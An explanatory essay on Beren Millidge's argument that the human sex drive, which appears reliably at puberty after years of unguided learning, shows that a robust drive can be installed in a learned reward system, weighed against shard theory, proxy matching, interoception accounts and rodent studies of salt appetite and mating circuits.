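# Beren Millidge on human sexuality as a case study of alignment

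## What Millidge's post argues

*Human sexuality as an interesting case study of alignment* is a short 2022 essay by Beren Millidge, a researcher in machine learning and neuroscience, about how the human sex drive develops. Children spend their first ten years or so learning about the world from whatever experiences they happen to have. Then, around puberty, nearly all of them acquire a strong new desire for something they have mostly never experienced. Millidge takes this as evidence that AI developers could similarly give a system that has already learned a great deal a strong and reliable desire for a particular thing.

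Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its designers intend. Writers on the subject often compare it to evolution. Natural selection has no intentions, but in this comparison it stands in for the designer, humans stand in for the AI system, and the goal is inclusive genetic fitness, meaning an organism's success in passing on its genes through its own offspring and those of relatives. The comparison usually serves as a warning. The Dynomight blog's *Indirect lessons from human alignment* sets out the common version, in which evolution settled what feels good to people and people pursue it, yet birth rates are dropping everywhere, so evolution failed and engineers should expect alignment to be hard. Millidge starts from the same comparison but draws a much more hopeful conclusion.

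The Astral Codex Ten blog post *What Can Fetish Research Tell Us* also uses sexuality as an example, suggesting, partly as a joke, that research on fetishes can help people understand AI alignment. Millidge is more interested in the ordinary case, where the sex drive ends up aimed roughly at what selection would favour.

Millidge took a doctorate in machine learning and computational neuroscience at Edinburgh, then worked at Oxford on how the brain learns, and in September 2022 became head of research at Conjecture. Conjecture (2022) had announced itself that April as a for-profit alignment startup in London. The essay is dated 27 November 2022 on Millidge's blog and appeared in late December on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two sites where alignment researchers discuss their work. The LessWrong version is labelled "mostly interesting questions", which is fair, since Millidge asks what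 happens in the brain at puberty but does not answer.

### The ideas the argument needs

A *world model* is a brain's or an AI's learned representation of how things are and what follows from what. *Reinforcement learning* (RL) is learning in which actions followed by reward become more likely, as when a child touches the biscuit tin, gets a biscuit and goes back to the tin. A *reward model* is a learned function that predicts how rewarding a situation is, even one the learner has never been in. An *innate drive* is a motivation whose basic machinery comes from the genome, so it does not have to be learned from reward.

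The last idea is the *pointers problem*, the problem of making an agent value a particular thing in the world when only concepts in the agent's own learned model represent that thing. The name comes from John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020), which uses other people's happiness as an everyday example. Most of us want our friends to be happy, not just to look happy, but we see only their faces and our brains have to infer how they feel. An AI that tried to learn our values by showing us pictures of possible worlds and asking which we liked best could end up serving our estimates of the things we care about instead of the things themselves. In one of Wentworth's cases, the AI learns that people prefer genocides to go unreported.

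Wentworth asks what in the outside world, or in another agent's model, corresponds to a concept like "happy", and what "corresponds" even means. Sometimes nothing corresponds, as when a person cares about the happiness of ghosts. Abram Demski (2021) later described the pointers problem as a cluster of related issues, with different readers taking different ones as primary. Millidge says only that evolution has solved "some variant" of the problem. Wentworth's AI has to work out what somebody else's concepts refer to, whereas Millidge's genome, which has no concepts, has to make a brain care about something that the brain will represent in its own way.

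### Six reasons to be impressed

Millidge begins by saying that almost all humans come to want sex, typically with partners of the opposite sex and in a way that would have led to children in the environment where humans evolved. In a footnote, he puts this success rate above 95 per cent, without giving a source, and he adds that he would be pretty happy with odds like that for AI.

Next comes timing. Hunger and thirst are there from the start, but sexuality has what Millidge calls a sudden "on switch" around puberty. The genome did its main work of building a brain long before. How does it exert such fine control so late? (He writes "decades" after birth, which is generous. His next point speaks of one decade.)

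By puberty, the brain has taken in years of experience and formed its own ways of representing people, bodies and relationships. Evolution controls none of this input, and no two childhoods are the same. The brain is also changing a great deal when the sex drive appears. Yet the drive appears very reliably. An engineer in the same position would have to add a new goal to a trained network without having seen the training data or knowing how the network had organised what it learned.

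Most of the argument depends on the fourth reason, which is that people want sex before they have had it. Adolescents often feel the desire before they even know quite what sex is, or at least they did, Millidge concedes in another footnote, before internet pornography was easy to find. If reinforcement learning had created the drive, Millidge writes, a person would go about life as usual, eventually have sex, find it highly rewarding, and only then adjust a little towards wanting more.

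A commenter on LessWrong objected that a sexual drive could precede sex and still be a by-product of reinforcement learning, since a simple reward circuit can produce a complicated set of desires. Millidge largely agreed. He accepted that reward shapes everyone's repertoire of sexual behaviour, and narrowed his claim to say that evolution somehow gets the reward model to reliably start including rewards for sex after a decade or so of other learning. This claim is better than the one in the post because it leaves reinforcement learning a large role in people's later behaviour, so that only the origin of the initial drive needs explaining.

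Sexuality also involves the pointers problem, because the brain comes to place high value on a state it previously did not know and mostly did not represent, and it directs the desire at particular people, such as a crush. Millidge supposes that genes do all this without needing any specific experience, though he hedges with "presumably". But if a child has no well-formed concept of sex before puberty, there is little in the world model for the drive to point at when puberty switches it on. The post leaves open whether the concept forms first and the drive then attaches to it, or the drive helps the concept to form.

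Last, the sex drive strongly influences behaviour and long-term goals. Millidge thinks an equally strong drive towards alignment in an advanced AI would put its makers in a good position.

The sex drive is an unusual case because its success and strength occur together with a late start, a decade of uncontrolled learning and no prior experience of the thing desired. Success and strength alone would not be very surprising, since hunger has both. The case weakens if the conditions are easier than Millidge supposes, for instance if the drive begins long before puberty or if children pick up more of it from other people.

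### Five qualifications

Millidge follows the six reasons with a second list, which includes some points against his own case. One is that the alignment is imperfect. If selection favours heterosexual sex leading to children, then homosexuality, asexuality and paraphilias (unusual and persistent sexual interests) are deviations. In the earlier blog version he added that it was unclear how far these deviations reduced fitness in ancestral conditions, because homosexuality in ancient Greece, or among soldiers at war, seems to have had little effect on whether men also had children. In the LessWrong version he drops that remark and defends evolution with the 95 per cent figure instead.

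He also grants that sex now leads to children less often, as falling birth rates show. Modern life is *off-distribution* for humans, meaning that its conditions differ from those in which sexual desire evolved. The desire has survived in these conditions, but its link to reproduction has largely broken. Whether that counts as a success depends on whether the target was the desire or reproduction. Millidge is struck by how well the desire has held up. He had expected pornography to change sexual behaviour more than it apparently has, though he allows that fully realistic virtual sex might yet do so.

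Experience can alter the drive. People often still want sex after a bad first experience, which Millidge counts as further evidence against the reinforcement-learning account. But severe abuse can have long-lasting effects, which suggests that something like reinforcement learning does adjust the drive. Culture also influences which sexual behaviours people engage in. In the LessWrong version, Millidge adds that experience probably works by shifting the representation of the concept the drive points to. On that view, two people from different cultures could have the same drive but want different things, because each has learned a different idea of what sex is.

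Millidge also bases an argument on the remaining qualification, which is that evolution gives people sexual desire but not the ability to find a willing partner. People have to learn that through something much closer to ordinary trial and error.

### Why the drive should be simple

Millidge argues that people have to learn the complicated skills needed to obtain sex, but the desire for it arrives without such learning. The desire therefore probably takes far less information to specify than the skills do, little enough for a genome to encode it reliably, so it must be fairly simple. If so, that is good news for anyone who hopes to understand the drive and build another.

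The argument depends on an unstated premise that selection would also have encoded courtship skills if they had been small enough to fit in the genome. That is doubtful, because what works in courtship varies a good deal from one society to another. Inborn skills might therefore be of little use even if the genome had plenty of room for them, in which case we could infer little about the size of the drive from their absence.

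On LessWrong, Millidge added a second argument based on hormones, which cause many of the changes of puberty. He describes them as extremely diffuse signals with very low bandwidth. A hormone spreads through the body and acts wherever cells respond to it, so it carries little information beyond roughly how much of it is present. It cannot selectively rewire individual synapses, the connections between neurons.

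This is the stronger of his two arguments, but it limits only what puberty adds. Genes could have laid down elaborate circuitry years earlier, and hormones would need to carry very little information to turn it on. The argument does make it unlikely that hormones rewire the adolescent brain in detail to fit whatever that particular brain has learned. Something else has to connect the drive to the person's own concepts.

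A drive might also be simple only because the brain around it is complex. If the brain reliably learns what people are and how they behave, the genome may need to add only a little to make some of that knowledge matter. The same addition would have no effect in a brain that hadn't learned anything.

### What the drive would act on

Millidge discussed that surrounding machinery in an essay on learned reward models, dated on his blog one day before the post on sexuality. He argued that any advanced AI that plans ahead will have to learn what it values. To plan, it must imagine possible futures and choose among them, so it needs some way to score a future that has not happened. This raises the question of whether a designer could write the scoring rule in at the start.

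Millidge considers a rule for an AI that is supposed to maximise the number of paperclips. If the rule scores what the AI observes, paperclips count only while the AI is looking at them, so it does best by staring at paperclips all day. Upgrading its cameras could also break the rule. If the rule instead scores the AI's internal estimate of the state of the world, the AI can give weight to paperclips that are out of sight, but the designer must know how the AI will represent a paperclip before it has learned to do so. The rule also stops fitting if the AI later changes how it represents things. Millidge thinks it is probably impossible to get this right ahead of time, and he notes that the pointers problem is one form of the same difficulty.

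His alternative is for the system to learn the rule from examples, which are states of the world paired with values. He writes this rule as a function u_θ(x), where x is a state and θ stands for parameters that training adjusts. The system generalises from the examples to new states. However, the function may generalise wrongly, and a planner searching for high scores will tend to find the states where the function is wrong.

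A designer who must write a rule for representations that do not yet exist is in much the same position as a genome. Millidge applied this idea to brains in a follow-up, Conjecture's *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (February 2023). On his account, much of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, starts out more or less random and builds a world model by general-purpose learning. The brain's basic reward signals are very simple by comparison. A reward model links the two by learning which states of the world model have gone with reward, and uses this to predict the reward of states the animal has only imagined.

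On this account, a new sexual drive would have to change what the reward model predicts, not install a finished desire throughout the brain. Generalisation could then carry the new value to situations the person had never experienced. That would explain how somebody can want sex before having it, even though the brain does a great deal of reinforcement learning. It does not explain how the change begins. A reward model learns from rewards the animal has actually received, and before the first sexual experience there are none from sex itself, so the first examples must come from somewhere else.

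### An existence proof and a research proposal

Millidge argues that since evolution has produced a robust and relatively aligned drive in the brain, which he calls a relatively "black-box" RL system, it must be possible to produce one in a system of that kind. He proposes studying how the brain does this and where it goes wrong, because the answer may offer a way to align AI.

The existence proof works even if nobody knows the mechanism, but it depends on three assumptions. The drive has to appear under roughly the conditions Millidge describes. The result has to count as "aligned", which is hard to judge when the target is a matter of interpretation. And the brain has to be similar enough to the AI systems in question for success in one to be evidence about the other.

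The research proposal also requires a mechanism that researchers can discover and that still works without the hormones and body that come with it in humans. The mechanism must also work for a different target, such as human welfare, which may be harder to identify than a potential mate. Millidge is optimistic mainly because he thinks engineers have more control than evolution over a system's design and training, and especially over the system after deployment. When a commenter pointed out that the brain's motivational systems took millions of years of trial and error, he answered that people could study the result and reimplement it without repeating the process, though he would prefer an approach with firmer theory behind it.

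All of this depends on understanding the mechanism. Millidge sketched a tentative explanation in his replies to comments, but the question is still open. In *Neuroscience of human sexual attraction triggers (3 hypotheses)* (2025), Steven Byrnes could offer only informed guesses about how a genome builds a brain that finds some people more attractive than others.

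## How a genome could attach a drive to a learned concept

In July 2022, a few months before Millidge wrote his post, the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that a genome cannot directly attach a drive to a learned concept. Turner begins with an engineer who wants an AI to value trees. The engineer has the same problem as Millidge's paperclip designer, because nobody can write a rule that counts the trees an AI believes exist until the AI has learned what a tree is. Turner thinks the same obstacle applies to genes and the fear of death. A child's idea of death forms in the cortex, which probably starts out random, and it won't form in the same place or the same way in every child. Genes therefore cannot specify a circuit that fires when a person thinks about death and makes them afraid. Turner calls this obstacle *information inaccessibility*.

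He draws the same conclusion about other thoughts, including those about family, status, being scammed and cheating on a partner. Sensory signals are different because genes do fix where nerve fibres from the eye enter the brain. Hardcoded circuitry (wiring that the genome lays down directly) could therefore take input from those fibres, detect something like a cute face and release reward. Turner does not object to circuits of that kind.

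Even if the sex drive is simple, as Millidge argues it must be, it can still be hard to attach to a learned concept. Picking one concept out of a million takes only about 20 bits, since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million, and a genome can hold far more than that. But 20 bits are enough only if the concept's location is known in advance, and each brain arranges its learned concepts differently.

Turner sees three possibilities. Genomes may have overcome the obstacle in a way that AI designers could copy, they may have overcome it in a way that designers can't copy, or they may never directly reach most of the interesting thoughts. In the last case, people come to fear death and love their families by some indirect route. Turner favours this answer and thinks it would matter a great deal for alignment, because designers might then be able to influence an AI's values without finding its concepts.

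One reply is that concepts might form in predictable positions relative to one another. If the brain always learns edges in one area, shapes in the next and people somewhere after that, a hardcoded circuit could find the concept "person" in its usual place. Turner responds that the brains of people blind from birth divide up the work very differently, so the circuit would not find the concept there, yet blind people care about others as much as anyone does. Either the circuit does not exist or it isn't what makes people care.

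This is a good argument against a circuit that checks a location, but not against one that checks content. A commenter suggested that genes might in effect store a few sample inputs and connect the drive to whichever learned neurons respond to them most strongly, wherever those happen to be. Turner accepts that such schemes are possible but expects nearly all of them to fail in practice. He first put the chance that evolution had found a workaround for thoughts about other people at under 4 per cent. After talking to Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, he gave about 8 per cent to the genome's having access to several interesting mental events. In August 2022 he went down to 3 per cent, partly because of a 1950s critique of the idea that chicks peck by instinct. (The pecking may grow out of movements the chick makes inside the egg.)

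These numbers are hard to use because they depend on what counts as direct access. Turner means a hardcoded circuit that fires if and only if a person has a certain thought. If genes only arrange for such a circuit to develop through learning, he counts that as indirect. Much of the disagreement with his critics is about where to draw this line. The distinction hardly matters for Millidge's purposes, since an indirect method that works reliably would do just as well.

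### Rewards that change with age

Turner and Quintin Pope developed an indirect account called *shard theory*. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, the Berkeley research group where Turner worked, briefly summarizes it in *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022). The theory holds that values are influences on decisions that become active in particular contexts, and that rewarding events create them. When a friend smiles, the brain's reward circuitry responds, and learning strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit or to tell a joke. After enough smiles, the person has a "friendship shard" that favours spending time with the friend whenever the friend is near.

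Pope suggested that the sex drive comes mostly from reward circuitry that changes with age, possibly with some inborn biases in what people pay attention to. The genome would only have to make certain sights, smells and sensations more rewarding after puberty, without having to find a concept of sex. These all arrive through channels that genes can act on. Ordinary learning would then attach value to the people and situations associated with them.

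This also offers an answer to Millidge's point that people want sex before they have had it. The reward model's first examples don't have to come from sex, because noticing someone attractive or sitting next to them may already be rewarding, and the model can generalise from there. The commenter who defended reinforcement learning against Millidge had shard theory in mind. Byrnes, who disagrees with Turner and Pope about much else, also thinks the innate reward function changes as the body develops.

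The account is attractive because the genome has to specify little, but it leaves a lot to learning. *Shard theory: is it true for humans?* compares it with psychology and neuroscience research and finds that it fits well with conditioning, in which an animal learns that one thing goes with another. The account explains less about top-down influences, which may make learned values less tied to the context in which they formed. This gap matters for explaining sexuality because people hear and read about sex long before they have direct experience. The theory also needs some kind of detector to determine which sights are rewarding in the first place.

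### Crude detectors and the concepts they find

Jacob Cannell, who has blogged about neuroscience and AI safety since 2010, thinks evolution overcame Turner's obstacle, and had to do so every time it added a learning system to older instincts. In *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022), he calls the method "correlation-guided proxy matching", or *proxy matching* for short. An old, hardcoded part of the brain contains a rough detector for something important. A newer part learns its own concepts from experience. At some stage of development, one of those concepts becomes active at nearly the same times as the detector, and the brain uses this correlation to connect the two. The learned concept then takes over the detector's role and keeps improving as the animal learns more.

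The detector can be very poor, because it only has to pick out its target from the other things the brain has learned by that stage. Cannell compares a newborn's face detector to a smiley-face detector. In *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* (2022), Byrnes describes the newborn's detector as responding to three dark blobs in a rough triangle. A mouse's detector for approaching birds likewise responds to a dark blob growing in the upper part of the mouse's view. Byrnes considers proxy matching "very much on the right track".

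Cannell's model case is imprinting, in which a newly hatched bird becomes attached to its mother and follows her. The innate detector responds to something like a large moving thing that stays nearby, which is nearly always a parent. He argues that sexual attraction extends the same method. Rough detectors first pick out the human form and then narrow the target using symmetry, body shape and secondary sexual characteristics, while other circuits turn attraction off for probable relatives. He thinks this explains why pictures, and even quite abstract humanoid shapes, can attract people.

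Turner disagreed, replying that imprinting relies on things an animal can see or hear, so the information was never inaccessible. He also asked what could detect a concept like "someone is cheating me". His objection has some force for cheating but much less for sex. Potential mates have shapes, voices and smells, so sexual attraction may be one of the easier cases.

Cannell proposes building up abstract concepts in steps. For jealousy, attraction first fixes attention on a particular person. Detectors for signs of interest, such as smiles, gaze and tone of voice, then help pick out the idea that this person is attracted to somebody else. An essay in Asterisk magazine describes a similar, earlier computer model. Ullman, Harari and Dorfman proposed in 2012 that an infant could use a simple detector for one object moving another to learn what hands are, and then use hands to learn where people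 are looking.

### A duckling with two features

Byrnes has sketched a circuit for imprinting that shows how the connection could form. *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022, revised 2025) uses the example of goslings, which imprint 13 to 16 hours after hatching. During those hours, whenever a simple visual area detects something mother-like, it sends a training signal to a separate learned circuit, which adjusts to respond strongly to whatever the bird is seeing. The training then stops permanently. The learned circuit's output travels along a genetically fixed line, so instincts can use it without a search through the rest of the brain.

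A toy version with a duckling needs only a little arithmetic. Suppose the duckling has learned two features, z₁ for its mother and z₂ for the reeds around the nest. Each is 1 when the thing is present and 0 when it is absent. The innate detector d is 1 when something large moves nearby and 0 otherwise. The learned circuit, or read-out, computes w·z = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂. Its weights start at zero, and after each moment they change by

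Δw = η(d − w·z)z

where η is a learning rate, say 0.1. The part in brackets is the gap between the detector and the read-out. Multiplying by z means that only the features present at that moment have their weights changed.

If the mother and the reeds always occur together, the first gap is 1 and both weights rise to 0.1. The next gap is 0.8, so both rise to 0.18. They keep rising equally until each is 0.5 and they add up to 1. If training stops there, the duckling is as strongly drawn to an empty reed bed as to its mother on open water.

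Now suppose that the mother sometimes leads the duckling out of the reeds during training. The gap closes on open water only if w₁ = 1, and in the reeds only if w₁ + w₂ = 1. Both conditions hold only when w₁ is 1 and w₂ is 0, and training on a mixture of the two situations moves the read-out towards these weights. The duckling then responds to its mother and ignores the reeds. It responds even when she is sitting still, which the original detector could not do.

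This rule does not specify which feature represents the mother. The genome has to supply the detector, the read-out, the learning rule and the hours in which they operate, and the duckling's experience supplies the address that Turner said was missing. The limit on hours matters because, if training continued for life, d would be 0 whenever the mother sat still, and each of those moments would lower the weight on her feature.

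The same rule can attach the drive to the wrong thing. If the only large moving things in those hours are a keeper's boots, a third feature, for boots, ends with a weight of 1 and the feature for the mother gets no weight. Real goslings do imprint on boots. The rule also depends on the brain already having the right feature, so a brain that had not yet formed any concept of its mother would attach the drive to whichever feature came closest to one.

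A real detector would also make many more mistakes than this one. Cannell points out that a poor cat detector used to label training pictures would pass its errors on to the system it trained. He suggests that the brain limits these errors by accepting a match only if it fits patterns its world model has already learned, so a stuffed toy might trigger the crude detector but not the learned concept.

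The toy example also fits Millidge's point about hormones. If the read-outs form in childhood, before they have much influence on behaviour, puberty only has to increase their output. Cannell does not say, however, when the matching for attraction happens.

### Older systems in the body

Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, argued that Turner had the order of events backwards. Organisms found food, escaped danger and reproduced long before any animal had a cortex, and some do so without neurons. By the time brains with elaborate world models evolved, bodies already had complicated regulatory systems. Evolution could therefore connect the new brain to the systems that already regulated hunger, without having to find the concept of food in the brain.

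Kulveit thinks the connection is mostly *interoception*, the sense of the body's internal state. The cortex learns by predicting its inputs, which include signals about heartbeat, hunger and arousal. To predict these signals well, it has to learn which things in the world affect them. The genome fixes a preferred value for some bodily signal, such as not being hungry, and the brain learns to see food as a way of reaching it. As everyday evidence, Kulveit cites the fear that people feel in their bodies when they just think about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon.

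On this account, the concept forms partly through predicting the signals that make up the drive, so the two don't have to be connected afterwards. This neatly avoids the address problem. The account suits sex particularly well, because animals were choosing mates long before they could think about them, and much of what changes at puberty is in the body.

Turner accepted that he should have discussed the older systems, but he doubted that they gave the genome access to abstract ideas and asked for evidence that they did. He could not see how bodily signals would make it easier to specify love for one's family. Sex raises a similar question. Interoception can explain how a brain learns that a certain person causes arousal, but not why the body responded to that person in the first place. To explain that, Kulveit's account probably needs detectors much like Cannell's.

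### Byrnes on attraction

Byrnes divides the brain into a part that learns from scratch, which includes the cortex, and a part that genes mostly hardwire, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. He uses *symbol grounding problem* to mean the problem of wiring a brain to single out a particular kind of real-world thing for special treatment. He warns against two easy answers. One is that the genome wires the right neurons to the drive, which doesn't explain how. The other is that the brain learns the connection, which doesn't explain where the training signal comes from. In the duckling, the signal comes from d.

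His general answer is that the brain has many learned read-outs, which he calls Thought Assessors, and that each predicts one response of the hardwired part, such as flinching, crying or getting goosebumps. According to the Asterisk essay, there may be hundreds or thousands of them. The essay cites two biological findings as support. The hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem contain a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types, as one would expect if the detailed evolved instructions were located there. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send separate signals to different parts of the insect's learning centre. These findings make the general design plausible but do not test any particular circuit, and the essay describes the theory as far from validated in its details.

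Byrnes adds a mechanism for detecting other people's feelings, which no simple visual detector could do. Thinking of being punched in the stomach makes a person cringe. Thinking of somebody else being punched uses some of the same neurons, so it produces a weaker version of the same signal. Byrnes calls this a transient empathetic simulation, and it gives hardcoded circuitry a usable signal about what another person feels. The simulation is fast and involuntary. It need not lead to kindness, since it could equally well set off envy or pleasure at a rival's pain.

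In *Neuroscience of human sexual attraction triggers (3 hypotheses)*, Byrnes applies these ideas to attraction. His simplest hypothesis is that brainstem detectors respond to certain visual features and connect directly to attraction circuits. Another is that people briefly simulate the bodily sensations of the person they are looking at. This would give the brain information about the size and shape of that person's body, which further innate circuits could then assess. Byrnes admits he is hazy on the details.

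Byrnes gives most of the space to his third hypothesis, that a sudden jump in physiological arousal, with a faster heartbeat and wider pupils, contributes to attraction if it comes at the moment of paying attention to a particular person. He thinks this is mainly true of women, and that it could explain why tall or powerful men attract them. His favourite evidence is a story told by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, who went on a date with a man she wasn't very interested in, felt her face flush and her stomach flutter, and decided she must be attracted to him. Then she went home and came down with flu. Byrnes takes this to show that arousal can cause attraction through an innate circuit. But she may have noticed her symptoms and drawn the wrong conclusion, which wouldn't require a special circuit.

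Byrnes calls the hypotheses speculative and says he wrote the post quickly, without thoroughly studying earlier research. He also assumes that some familiar stereotypes hold across cultures. His preprint *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) addresses the same problem for compassion, friendship and spite. In the forum version, he says a full solution would be readable pseudocode that fits people's behaviour, makes evolutionary sense and comes with an account of how neurons carry it out. Nobody has such a solution yet for sexual attraction.

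### Millidge's own answer

In the comments on *Human sexuality as an interesting case study of alignment*, a reader raised the fear of death, pointing out that nobody is born knowing what death is or learns to avoid it by dying. Millidge replied that people have hardwired fear reactions to certain situations and separately learn a concept of death, which may at first carry no emotion. The fear becomes attached to the concept because the two keep occurring together. After that, anything that brings death to mind can cause fear, including things that did not exist when humans evolved.

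His example is a teleporter that destroys a traveller's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. Some people feel strongly that this would be death, and others don't. Teleporters have never existed, so no hardwired reaction can explain the difference. It must come from what each person has learned to think death is. On this view, fiction and culture matter a lot because they help train the concept.

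Millidge called the process "Steven Byrnes' proxy matching", although the term is Cannell's. Children would gradually form an idea of sex and romance from what they see and hear, and the reactions that come with puberty would later give this idea its emotional force. This fits Millidge's suggestion that culture changes what people want by changing the concept the drive points to. It would also settle a question Millidge left open in the post, since the concept would have to form before the drive could attach to it.

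Millidge expected a similar process to explain human values in general and promised to write more about it. In *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023), he argues that values are mostly social products, held in the brain as webs of associations between words and only loosely connected to innate drives. If he is right, the sex drive is a poor guide to most human values because it is unusually closely tied to biology.

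### Where the accounts make different predictions

Mistaken attractions cannot show which of the four accounts is right, because all four start from fairly crude signals and so predict that pictures and other substitutes will sometimes set off the drive.

Timing is more useful for telling the theories apart. If attraction works like imprinting, early experience should have a large effect during a limited period, and later experience should do little to reverse it. Under shard theory, change should be more gradual and continue for as long as the rewards do. Biologists can test this by having one species raise the young of another, and researchers can test Cannell's idea about relatives by studying unrelated children who grow up together.

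The accounts also differ on how quickly a new desire can appear. In the simplest version of shard theory, a person or animal values a thing only after it has led to reward. Byrnes's design allows a faster change, because hardcoded circuitry can start rewarding a prediction it previously ignored as soon as the body's state changes. An experiment on rats and salt is directly relevant to this difference.

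If attraction depended mainly on innate visual detectors, it should develop abnormally in people who are blind from birth, but blindness would matter much less if the detectors were spread across several senses. Kulveit's account relies mainly on signals from inside the body, so losing those signals should disrupt desire even in someone who can see. Byrnes's arousal hypothesis requires precise timing. A jump in heart rate while a woman is looking at a man should make him more attractive to her, but general excitement about something else should not.

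## What biology says about the post's premises

Millidge's argument depends on three biological premises: people want sex before they have experienced any reward from it, puberty adds the drive through a signal that carries little information, and learning in the decade before puberty hardly matters. Most of the direct evidence comes from rodents, because researchers can control what a mouse has experienced and switch particular neurons on and off.

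### Wanting something that has never been good

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, trained 12 rats in a cage where a metal lever sometimes came out of the wall with a sound. A tube then squirted water about three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth. The rats found this disgusting and learned to back away from the lever. They approached and nibbled a second lever, which came before sugar water. A third lever predicted nothing.

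After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that mimic severe salt deficiency, which the rats had never experienced. The next day, the researchers presented the levers again, without any salt water. The rats went to the salt lever the first time it appeared, and sniffed and gnawed it, though salt that strong had always tasted unpleasant to them. They didn't approach the other levers any more than before, so the drugs had not just made them more active. Once their salt levels recovered, the rats were much less attracted to the salt lever.

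Robinson and Berridge describe the change with a model that, slightly simplified, gives the value of a cue as

V = r + log κ + γV′

Here r is the value learned in the past, κ depends on the state of the body, and γV′ is the discounted value of whatever comes next. During training κ is 1, so log κ is 0 and adds nothing to the learned value. If r is −2, γV′ is 0, and salt deficiency raises log κ to 5, the total value rises from −2 to 3 with no new learning. The formula does not explain how the brain applies κ to the salt lever but not to the sugar lever.

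In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024), Byrnes proposes that one of the rat's learned read-outs predicts salt whenever the lever appears, whether or not the rat needs any, and that hardcoded circuitry responds differently to this prediction when the body is short of salt. This explanation replaces an earlier one in *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats*, which Byrnes now says contains lots of mistakes. The new explanation fits the result well, but the simplest version of shard theory does not, because nothing rewarding had ever followed the salt lever.

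Byrnes compares this with an experiment by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine, in which hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. When the rats were thirsty instead of hungry, they favoured the lever over the chain only if they had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty. Byrnes suspects that timing explains the difference. The salt arrived as soon as the lever withdrew, after eight seconds, but a thirsty rat had to press its lever, walk to the dispenser and open a flap. In one of these studies, a change in hunger immediately affected how often rats opened the flap but not how often they pressed the lever.

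If Byrnes is right, the fast route works only over a few seconds or steps, but people act on desires for things much further off. His example is a person spell-checking a job application because their crush wants them to find work before they date. The person finds even the spell-checking worthwhile because of the crush, but it doesn't make their heart race. Desire might therefore start in hardcoded circuitry but turn into plans mostly through ordinary learning.

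Sex is also a harder case than salt. The rats already knew what the salt tasted like, and only their desire for it was new. A person who has never had sex has no comparable memory that a change in the body could revalue. Taste buds signal directly to the brain that salt is in the mouth, which gives a read-out something reliable to learn from. No sense organ detects a suitable partner, so the brain has to work that out from sights, sounds, smells and touch. It therefore needs detectors of the kind that Cannell and Byrnes propose.

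### Mating circuits in inexperienced mice

In male mice, the signal comes largely from chemical cues. In *A neural circuit for male sexual behavior and reward* (2023), Daniel Bayless and colleagues traced a circuit from the chemical senses to the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis (BNST), then to the preoptic part of the hypothalamus, and from there to areas that control movement and reward. According to Goldman's *Stanford Medicine scientists locate key brain circuit* (2023), the males were adult virgins that had not seen a female since weaning at three or four weeks. They did not mate when the team silenced the preoptic neurons. Stimulating those neurons made a male that had just ejaculated start mating again within about a second, instead of the usual five days.

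*Male mice hard-wired to recognize sex of other mice* (Goldman, 2019) describes an earlier study in which the same laboratory found about 1,000 neurons on each side of the BNST that respond more strongly to an unfamiliar female than to an unfamiliar male. The males in the study had met no females except their mothers and sisters, yet they tried to mate within minutes of meeting an unfamiliar one. When the researchers silenced these neurons, males neither mated with females nor fought other males. Stimulating the neurons made a male try to mate with another male.

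It is less clear whether males rely on these cells to recognise another animal's sex. In *Transformations of Neural Representations* (*Nature*, 2022), another group found that related BNST neurons control social behaviour independently of identifying another animal's sex. The males in that study had social experience, so the two results may be compatible. The preoptic neurons also probably don't account for all of sexual desire. According to the review *Advancing insights into the neuroendocrine basis of socio-sexual interactions in mammals*, damage to the preoptic area in rodents disrupts mating but not the sniffing of potential partners, whereas damage to the BNST impairs both.

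The later stages of the circuit are also unselective. Males mount inanimate objects when researchers stimulate the preoptic neurons. *A circuit that integrates drive state and social contact to gate mating* (Salay, Tsao and Anderson, 2025) found the same with three-dimensional dummies, and showed that the mounting depended on touch but not on sight. Most of the information about which partners are suitable must therefore enter the circuit earlier. This supports Millidge's guess that the core of the drive is simple, but it isn't evidence that the whole system is simple.

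Nirao Shah, who led the Stanford work, thinks humans very likely have similar neurons, but these experiments tested only mice. The BNST cells that distinguish the sexes in male mice did not do so in females, and removing them from females had no obvious effect on social behaviour.

### What this leaves for reinforcement learning

The mouse experiments show that an animal can want to mate before mating has rewarded it, but they don't rule out a role for reward. Stimulating the preoptic neurons releases dopamine, and mice will stimulate them themselves if they can, so the circuit that drives mating also supplies reward. A male might get some reward just from approaching a female and learn from that, though he would have to learn fast, since he tries to mate within minutes.

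People have years to learn about sex before they first have it. A commenter on *Human sexuality as an interesting case study of alignment* pointed out that people see sex and sexual desire in fiction and dreams before they experience them, and suggested that a biological reward system, imitation and fiction might be enough. A reward model could then generalise from imagined experience as well as from everyday rewards, such as sitting next to someone attractive.

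The premise therefore holds if it means only that people can desire something before they have had any rewarded experience of it. Millidge's claim that the drive arises "mostly without RL" doesn't follow from this. His later, narrower claim that evolution gets a reward model to start including rewards for sex fits the evidence much better. Byrnes's account gets the most support from the salt experiment.

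### Early hormones and late hormones

Biologists distinguish two kinds of hormonal effect. *Organizing effects* occur before or around birth and permanently change how the brain develops, including which neurons survive and what they connect to. *Activating effects* come later and change how existing circuits behave, usually only while the hormone is present.

Charles Phoenix and colleagues set out the distinction in 1959, after giving testosterone to pregnant guinea pigs. As adults, the female offspring responded less to the hormones that normally bring on female mating behaviour, and mounted more when given testosterone. The same hormones in adulthood thus had different effects depending on exposure to testosterone before birth.

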